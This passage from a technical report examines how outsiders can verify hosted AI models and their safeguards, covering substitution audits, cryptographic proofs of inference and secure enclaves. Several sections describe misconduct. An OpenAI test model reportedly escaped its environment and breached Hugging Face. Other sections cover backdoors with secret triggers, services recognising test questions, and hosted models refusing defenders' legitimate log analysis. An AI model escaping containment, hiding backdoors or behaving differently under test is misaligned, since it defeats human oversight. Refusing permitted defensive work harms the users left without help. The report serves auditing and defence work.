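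Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which looked artificial have led to real losses before. In 2016, an attacker exploited one to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. Bypassing a filter also doesn't require advanced mathematics. If a large model can read a cipher or an obscure language that its filter cannot, a user can write the forbidden request in that. The theorems matter most for outsiders who distrust a provider and want to place their own filter around its model, because the proofs describe exactly that situation.

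More computing power would not have helped in the venom and toxin cases, because a chemist who wants a painkiller and one who wants a poison may type the same question. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes for users it has vetted.

### Which model is answering?

A provider can cut its costs by advertising one model and running a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model services at three resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers matched the advertised model's characteristic style. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of a set of medical questions right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Official providers may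 also substitute models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its own Kimi model's.

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a hidden instruction could often make one model claim to be another. Trained classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model's text from that of a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) provides an established statistical test that compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a genuine copy. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, mixing genuine and substitute answers could make this test no better than chance.

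Honest providers make testing harder, because they run the same model in different ways. Some change its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, and others add standing instructions or penalise repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model and uses them to measure how surprising each answer is:

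*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. For each token, *s* is the surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), *H* is the expected surprisal at that point under the model's distribution, and *σ*² is the variance. Genuine answers should have a *z* near zero. An unusual temperature setting shifts every answer's score a little, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. If the provider has substituted another model, some answers still have high scores after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with a *z* above 3 and flags the batch if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce. That threshold was between 5 and 8 in a batch of 200.

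Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 apparently honest services, and it wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of audits. They then simulated providers that used a substitute for 10% of 200 requests. The test detected at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip. Versions of two earlier tests, adjusted to allow for the same honest variation, detected none of the simulated providers in the settings where the team compared the tests.

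The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the advertised model. In one setting, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release produced a quarter of the answers. A positive result also does not prove fraud. For example, one provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

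The auditor needs the weights to run the test, so it cannot check a service's claim to be running GPT-5 or Claude. For closed models, outsiders can at least detect that something has changed. Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible next words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and compared the log probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and tracking one service for a year would cost about 14 cents. But only 23% of the services they could reach through a large marketplace returned log probabilities.

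Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, managed without them. They looked for prompts on which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to upset this balance. They found such prompts for most of the 131 services they tested. Neither method reveals what changed or whether it matters. A new safety filter, a cheaper chip and a backdoor could all produce the same result, and neither method would detect a service that was dishonest from the start.

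### Behaving well under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a well-known example of closed software that behaved differently when it was being tested. In cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year onwards, the engine software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect official emissions tests. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

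Official tests missed this for years because they followed a fixed, published routine. In 2013 and 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

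The researchers had no access to the source code, but they succeeded because they tested the cars in conditions the software could not distinguish from normal driving. An auditor of a hosted model can try the same thing, and Mei and colleagues took many of their prompts from real conversations for this purpose. But a hosted provider sees every question and the account it came from, whereas the carmaker received no signal from a car on the road that there were test instruments in the boot. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can recognise standard test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which introduced one of the tests Mei and colleagues compared with theirs, acknowledges that nobody had tried the test against a provider who knew how it worked.

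Safeguards are harder to audit in this way than a model's identity. To check whether a filter is running, an auditor has to send requests it should block, and these do not look like ordinary use. A refusal shows only that the service refused that request, from that account, on that day. The provider might exempt a favoured customer, and no test from another account would reveal it. Nor would any feasible number of queries reveal a backdoor that opens only for a secret signature, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022.

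Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries will overlook failures and learn little about their causes. They argued that rigorous audits also need the weights, documentation and training details. A provider could give these to selected inspectors, or prove cryptographically which model produced an answer, without publishing the model.

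### What control costs the users

Customers of a hosted system can lose access through no fault of their own. The export control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline applied only to foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, and most customers waited 19 days to get it back. The order followed the Amazon report, but Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the report's one working exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether the order was justified, but businesses that had built products on Fable 5 faced the same outage either way.

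Filters also block requests from people who are defending themselves. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, and the company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading hosted models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company. GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, was useful here because it did not refuse.

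The intruder turned out to be a system OpenAI was testing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown flaw in other software, and points to the danger of such models when their safeguards are off. OpenAI's control over its hosted products did not prevent the breach, because the safeguards on a public service do not apply to the provider's own staff or to a model being tested without those safeguards.

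Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack. A provider could also vet security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, as Anthropic did when it gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. This helps only defenders who are approved before they need it. The export control order also cut off access to Mythos 5.

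## Can a cryptographic proof show that the promised model and safeguards were run?

To identify a hosted model from its answers, outsiders need its weights, which the provider of a closed model keeps secret. Verifiable computing avoids this problem by having the provider attach a proof that a stated computation produced the answer. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the provider's secret inputs, such as the weights.

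For a model with a safety filter, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The provider publishes two commitments, one to the model's weights and one to the filter's. A commitment can be a single hash that depends on every weight.
2. A customer sends a request, *x*.
3. The provider runs the filter on the request and, if the request passes, runs the model. It keeps a record of every intermediate number.
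4. The provider uses this record to compute a proof, and sends it with the answer, *y*.
5. The customer's computer checks the proof against *x*, *y* and the two commitments.

The proof establishes that the provider knows weights *W* and *V*, matching the commitments, for which either filter(*V*, *x*) = pass and *y* = model(*W*, *x*), or filter(*V*, *x*) = block and *y* is the standard refusal. A provider that swapped the model or skipped the filter would have to prove a false statement. The systems described below prove only the model's part, but a filter is usually a much smaller network, so including it should add little computation.

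### From a neural network to equations

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, so the provider first rounds the model's weights. A neuron with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4 then gives the equation 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, needs more than 100 million multiplications for one pass. Some steps, such as exponentials, can't be written exactly as additions and multiplications. For these, NanoZK uses public tables of 65,536 input-output pairs each, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

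The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 7, then 3 × 3 = 9 would count as 2, and a dishonest provider could claim that the product is 2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and limits the size of every quantity so that nothing can wrap around unnoticed.

Checking the equations one at a time would take the customer as long as running the model. Most proof systems for large models instead use the sumcheck protocol. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this protocol as reducing a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind.

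As a small example, let *h*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*. The provider claims that *h* sums to 11 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds up the two cases for *y* and sends what remains, *q*(*x*) = 5*x* + 3. The customer checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, then picks a random value for *x*, say 4. The claim to check is now *q*(4) = 23.
2. The provider sends *h* with *x* set to 4, which is *r*(*y*) = 7*y* + 8. The customer checks that *r*(0) + *r*(1) = 8 + 15 = 23, then picks a random value for *y*, say 10. This gives *r*(10) = 78.
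3. The customer calculates *h*(4, 10) = 8 + 30 + 40 = 78, which matches.

A provider that claimed 12 would have to send a different line from 5*x* + 3 in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the customer happens to pick that point, the provider has to defend another false claim, which the customer detects in the last step. Real systems choose from such a large set of numbers that a pick that lets the provider escape is practically impossible. A sum with a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

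With a real model, the customer cannot do the last calculation because it involves secret weights. The provider instead opens the commitment at that one point, meaning it gives the value there and evidence that the value matches the commitment. The provider can also derive the "random" choices by hashing its own messages, so the customer does not have to be online.

The provider does nearly all the work in this arrangement. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider must also encode and commit to the intermediate values, which can take far more memory than the model. Sable's record of a 32-billion-weight model processing a 16,384-token text contains about 600 billion numbers and 700 billion table lookups.

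### What proofs cost

In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens with GPT-2 took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving the computation took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that the cores could work on at the same time.

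These are published figures for larger models:

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time or speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One RTX 3090 | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One processor core | 150 seconds per token | Not stated |
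| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |

At zkPyTorch's rate, proving a 500-token answer, roughly a page of text, would take 500 × 150 = 75,000 seconds, or about 21 hours. At FlashProve's rate, proving the same answer would take less than five seconds of chip time.

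The hardware explains part of this gap. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* also notes that the zkPyTorch preprint describes no experimental setup, and that the company Attestable calls its own numbers alpha results. Comparisons on the same model are more reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model Anthropic used to test FlashProve.

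Generating a proof still takes far more computation than generating an answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary serving. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

A provider could save money by proving only some of its answers. Suppose it commits to every answer, and an auditor then picks one in a hundred at random for it to prove. At FlashProve's overhead, the proofs would roughly double the cost of the service. As with the fingerprint probes of OML 1.0, a provider that cheated on 5% of its answers would have only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 checks.

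### What the newest proofs cover

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment serves about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

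By default, each proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and cannot check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Solberg points out that the proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short.

Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, where customers want to know whether a hosting company is running the published file.

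Both systems prove that a whole-number version of the model was run, and that version behaves differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 and the original pick the same next token 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched FlashProve's model at every position. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number version. Safety tests would have to use that version too, since results for the original may not carry over.

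Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published two months before FlashProve, found no such proofs at the four AI vendors it studied. It rated the proofs as still needing research, a category for technology five to ten years away. The speed of the newest systems suggests that this estimate may be too long.

### Checking a random part of the computation

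Spot checks cost much less than full proofs. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, proposed a protocol in March 2026 that follows a random path backwards through the network:

1. The provider, which has already published a commitment to the weights, runs the model. It sends the answer with a commitment to the output of every neuron.
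2. The customer picks a random neuron in the last layer.
3. The provider reveals that neuron's output and weights, and the outputs of all the neurons that feed into it. The customer recalculates the neuron's output and compares.
4. The customer picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the request.

Checking a single random neuron would not be enough. Two models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so a check there would probably pass even if the provider ran the wrong model. Checking a path also ties the answer to the customer's request, which the provider cannot alter.

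On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, verification took 12.44 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 megabytes. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model.

However, the guarantee is weaker. The protocol has what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, which means it detects when a provider runs a substantially different model and submits that model's genuine record. In their supporting experiments, the test distinguished the chat version of Llama 2 from the base version. Their attempts to forge records all failed over about 3.5 million path checks, but they have not proved that a better forgery is impossible.

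A provider that tampers with a single neuron is much harder to catch. In a layer of *N* neurons, one path finds the altered neuron with a probability of at most 1/*N*. If *N* is 4,096, the customer would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the guarantee is stronger for a classifier with only two possible outputs, which would include a simple safety filter, because cheating can only flip the result. But changing one neuron in the middle of the network could flip it, so the same limit seems to apply. The protocol also reveals some real weights and intermediate values with every check.

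*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider serves the original model with its normal software and commits to a record of the run. A program then selects blocks of the computation at random, and the provider proves that each is correct to within normal rounding error. As with proofs of randomly chosen answers, checking more blocks makes cheating harder to hide.

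By default, Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups and sets the threshold for wrong computation at one half. A provider that gets half of a group wrong has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection, but the system offers no guarantee against one that gets slightly less than half wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073, and the proof takes about 6.6 times the resources.

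This tolerance is a poor fit for safety filters. If the samples were drawn from the filter and the model together, a provider could skip the filter entirely and stay well below the threshold, because the filter uses so little computing. Song's first version leaves out external classifiers, but a provider could separately commit to one and prove its runs.

### Proofs about training

A proof that the committed model ran is more useful if outsiders also know something about that model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls a zero-knowledge proof of training. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a set of texts, but reveals the texts only after the developer has committed to the finished weights. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot tune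 the model to the test.

The auditor could use this to test a safeguard, for example by measuring how strongly the model favours refusals on a secret list of dangerous requests. The score would apply only to those requests, so it would not rule out a jailbreak or a backdoor triggered by a secret signature.

The proof shows only how the finished model performs on the auditor's texts. Despite its name, it does not cover the training data, the updates to the weights or the method that calculated them. The computation it requires therefore does not depend on how long training took. For a 512-token test on one A100 chip, Liang and colleagues report times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up measurements of separate operations on made-up data, so a complete proof could take a different amount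 of time.

Proving training takes much longer. Xia and colleagues cite a system for proving low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. Proving one step took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four weeks. That might be acceptable for the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse, since the developer needs to prove it only once. Pretraining would take far longer to prove. Outsiders could instead repeat it, as Gensyn allows with OPEN-1B, but this requires publishing the data.

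Some government rules on AI depend on how much computing a developer used for training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators currently rely on developers to report this figure, and propose using zero-knowledge proofs to verify it.

### Proving and preventing

A valid proof shows that the committed filter ran, but not that the filter works well. A provider could commit to a filter that lets everything through, and all its proofs would be valid. If a jailbreak gets past a good filter, the proof is still valid, because the filter ran and passed the request. Customers need separate evidence of how well the filter works, and they need to know that this evidence is about the committed filter.

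A proof also does not prevent anyone from running the model without the filter. Song states that the proof concerns a record the provider holds, not what any particular machine did. The provider can run a second, unfiltered copy and never produce proofs for it. An employee with access to the weights, or someone who steals them, can do the same.

Proofs therefore restrain a provider only if somebody refuses answers that lack them. Customers can do this for a protective safeguard. A bank, for example, could set its software to discard any reply without a valid proof, and would have good reason to keep that setting. But the customer may be the person a restrictive safeguard is meant to stop. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will read them with or without a proof, and nobody else can reject them.

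Cryptographic proofs are more promising where an AI system needs someone else's cooperation to act. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal rule for AI agents that make transactions on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The rule takes a transaction and its proof and returns "accept" or "reject". If those computers enforce the rule, an agent cannot make the transaction without a valid proof, whatever machine the agent runs on.

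Regulators could also demand proofs. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could help those who want providers to serve only approved models. A regulator could penalise a known provider for answers that come without a proof, but would need other ways to find undeclared copies of a model. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including proofs, and judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

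### What the proofs assume

Every proof system in this section relies on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, so none is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power. NanoZK and zkLLMPoT rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which here means finding how many times a point on an elliptic curve was added to itself, given only the point and the result. Anyone who could solve this problem, for example with a large quantum computer, could make a commitment match different weights and so "prove" that a substitute was the promised model.

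Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. Solberg calculates that a cheating provider would have about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of succeeding against Sable, if the hash function behaves like a random one. However, hash-based proofs are larger. FlashProve's take up almost 19 megabytes, while those of zkLLM, which uses elliptic curves, are under 200 kilobytes.

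Software errors can undermine a proof system even if its mathematics is sound. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to show that their protocol is secure, and wrote a slow reference verifier in it. The fast verifier that people would normally use is a separate C++ program. It agreed with the reference on every test proof, but nobody has proved that it always will. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

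Providers can prepare for one of these mathematical assumptions turning out to be false. If customers record when they checked each proof, the proofs they checked before the assumption was shown to be false remain good evidence. For later answers, the provider would have to switch to a proof system that does not depend on the false assumption and publish new commitments. Someone would also have to confirm that the new commitments are to the same weights as the old ones.

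## Can secure hardware make a secret system checkable and keep its safeguards in place?

A cryptographic proof lets customers check an answer without trusting the provider's computers, but producing the proof takes tens of times as much computing as producing the answer. Secure hardware can require much less computing, because customers agree to trust one more company, the chip's manufacturer. The chip keeps a program separate from the rest of the computer and signs a statement identifying that program.

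The separate area is called a secure enclave. Early enclaves held one small program. Newer types, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, hold a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that AMD's chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never holds, and detects attempts to swap or replay the memory's contents. The cloud company can still switch the enclave off, but its software should not be able to read the contents or change them unnoticed.

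### From start-up to answer

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what an enclave is running. Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on a cloud company's server:

1. The server starts an enclave from a software image, a file that contains the operating system and the programs. Before any of this software runs, a small security processor inside the chip hashes the image. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
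2. The software in the enclave generates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The security processor writes a report containing the measurement, the enclave's public key and the version of its own firmware. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer fixed in the chip.
4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the measurement with the published one for the software it expects.
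5. If both checks succeed, the developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and sends them. The enclave decrypts them in its protected memory and starts answering requests.

Users can run the same checks before they send a private question. The report must include the public key, because otherwise the cloud company could show a genuine report but supply its own key.

A developer could put a safety filter in the image too, with code that passes every request through it and checks the hash of the weights. A matching measurement would then show that the filter is present, and the enclave would stop the operator from switching it off, though the filter could still miss a jailbreak.

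Asad and colleagues list what users of AMD's enclaves have to trust. AMD must have built no backdoor into the chip and must keep its signing keys safe, and the security processor's firmware must have no exploitable flaw. Whoever houses the server must not physically attack the hardware. The software in the enclave must also be sound, because a measurement only identifies it. If an image contains a backdoor, the chip will still sign an accurate report about that image.

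### Why the approved software must be public

Users also need to know which measurements to accept. If they rely on the developer to tell them, the developer could send one person the measurement of a special version that records that person's questions. The chip's signature would be genuine, and nobody else would see that version.

A public log of approved software makes this much harder to hide. The log lists the measurement of every approved version, and users' devices accept only versions on the list. Each new entry changes a hash that covers the whole list, so anyone who kept an earlier hash can tell if the developer later removes or alters an entry. The developer can still approve a harmful version, but doing so leaves permanent public evidence.

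Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log of this kind for the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a relevant update is available. A harmful version could therefore run for weeks before researchers could examine it. Apple mostly gives them compiled programs, along with a small part of the source code. If they had all of it and a reproducible build, they could trace each measurement back to source code they can read.

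### Testing a secret model with secret questions

When an auditor tests a closed model, the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) design a protocol that keeps both secret, even on a server that belongs to someone else.

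The preparation step is optional. Enclaves may have too little memory for the full model, so the developer sends the encrypted weights to an enclave that stores each weight with fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions and returns the smaller one in encrypted form. It also publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.

An audit begins when a new enclave starts from a public image and publishes an attestation containing its public key. The developer uses this key to encrypt and send the model, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either party's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It releases only a single overall score, so the test code has little room to leak the model's weights. The enclave then publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of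 the model, the test code and the questions.

**Attested use.** Another enclave fetches the audit record from the log and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the record. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted request. The answer comes with a further attestation that links the model's hash, the request, the answer and the audit score. The user can keep this as evidence, for example to show a regulator that an audited model gave a dangerous answer.

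The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that they had reduced to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and repeated the tests without an enclave:

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Price per hour | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $0.38 | $5.80 |
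| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $0.19 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $0.38 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, L40S graphics chip | 202 | $0.89 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the graphics chip. The enclave itself slowed the same four cores by only about 10%. Most of the difference comes from doing without a graphics chip, which Amazon's enclaves could not use. The enclave also roughly doubled the price per token, mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their figure is for ordinary processor cores without the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the chip.

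The reduced model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the graphics chip. It gave 12 toxic answers in 500, and the full-precision model gave 13. The protocol allows a developer to audit the reduced model and then offer users the full one, on the grounds that the two behave alike. The toxicity results are reassuring, but refusals could differ in ways that 500 prompts don't reveal, so it would be safer to audit the version that people use.

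Enclaves can now include graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues forecast that a finished system on such chips might have an overhead as low as five times, which would be far below FlashProve's 72 to 94 times. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google, which sells the system, claims a "near-zero performance penalty" for the TPU 8tx, which extends an enclave to Google's own AI chips. The article also notes that key security details remain unpublished.

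### Attested services in 2026

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect users' privacy. An iPhone encrypts each request to a small group of servers after confirming that their measurements are in the public log. The servers delete the request after answering it. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging so that even its staff cannot read requests while repairing a fault.

Apple also plans for attackers who can reach the hardware. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and carry single-use credentials that don't identify the user, so someone who broke into one server could not steer a chosen person's requests to it. Some of this assurance depends on conventional auditing.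 In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young reports on Apple's controls over how it prepares the servers, for the year to April 2026.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all hardware in this fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's signing keys should not be enough to make an iPhone accept a false attestation. The servers did not have all these protections at first because Apple was adding them gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

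Other companies sell similar protection. Google's Private AI Compute also uses enclaves and a public record of its server software. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a planned feature that would let an assistant remember things across a person's devices. Google would have to protect stored data for as long as the memory lasts, whereas Apple's servers keep nothing. The Canadian developer Cohere encrypts requests to its Model Vault service so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read them. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the service so auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data.

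| System | Status in 2026 | Does it verify privacy? | What does it identify? | Does it verify a misuse safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use; Google data centres added in June | Yes | The server software | No |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use; memory planned | Yes | The server software | No |
| Cohere's Model Vault | On sale; source code to follow | Yes | The serving software, once published | No |
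| Attestable Audits | Research prototype | Yes | The exact model | Only the model's score on a chosen test |

Private services of this kind can make misuse harder to catch. Anthropic found the scientists in its chikungunya case by searching stored conversations and linking accounts. Apple's design deliberately rules out both. A provider could still run a filter inside the enclave and let users verify it, but the provider could not review conversations later to catch what the filter missed.

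### Training inside an enclave

An enclave can also attest to how a developer made a model. It hashes the starting weights, the training data and the training code, runs the training, and signs a statement that links these hashes to the finished weights. Outsiders don't have to repeat the run, which they must do to check OPEN-1B, and the developer doesn't have to publish the data. If the code also draws its random numbers inside the enclave, the developer cannot plant the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random numbers.

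Schnabl and colleagues suggest that their preparation step could cover fine-tuning. A developer could then show that it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Google is already marketing the TPU 8tx for fine-tuning on private data. Attesting the pretraining of a large model is harder, because all of the thousands of chips involved would have to be part of the protected system. The attestation would identify the data but wouldn't show that it was harmless. An auditor could send code into the enclave to search the data, but the search would find only what the code was written to detect.

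### Who has the machine?

Enclaves are more effective against some adversaries than others. A company that hosts someone else's model might want to read customers' questions, substitute a cheaper model, or turn off a filter that slows the service down. Attestation works well against such a company because customers check it themselves and can withhold their questions if the check fails.

Enclaves can also prevent misuse that cryptographic proofs can only reveal. If the developer releases the weights only to enclaves with an approved measurement, the operator never has a copy that could run without the filter. This doesn't restrain the developer, who has the original weights and can run them anywhere.

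Some companies now want to put secret models on customers' own machines. Fortanix (2026) announced in October that its software lets banks, hospitals and governments run proprietary models on their own premises, and releases the keys only after attestation. VAST Data offers a similar product, DataEnclave, in which the customer controls the keys to the data and the model's developer controls those to the weights. Both companies present this as a way to protect the developer's intellectual property and the customer's data. A developer could use the same arrangement to enforce a safeguard by releasing the keys only to a software image that contains a filter. The customer would then have the model on their own machine but be unable to delete the filter, which is what OML is meant to achieve.

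However, AMD's security model assumes that whoever houses the server will not attack it physically. If the customer is the adversary, the safeguard has to stop the person who houses the server, who can open the case in private and take as long as they like.

A successful attack also does more damage when the secret is a model. An attacker who breaks into one of Apple's servers might read some users' requests until Apple finds out. An attacker who extracts a model's weights has them permanently, and can fine-tune them and share them with anyone. Schnabl and colleagues describe a similar conflict in their design. Running an audit on enclaves from several chip makers would let people choose which maker's attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the model and the audit questions.

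### What researchers have broken

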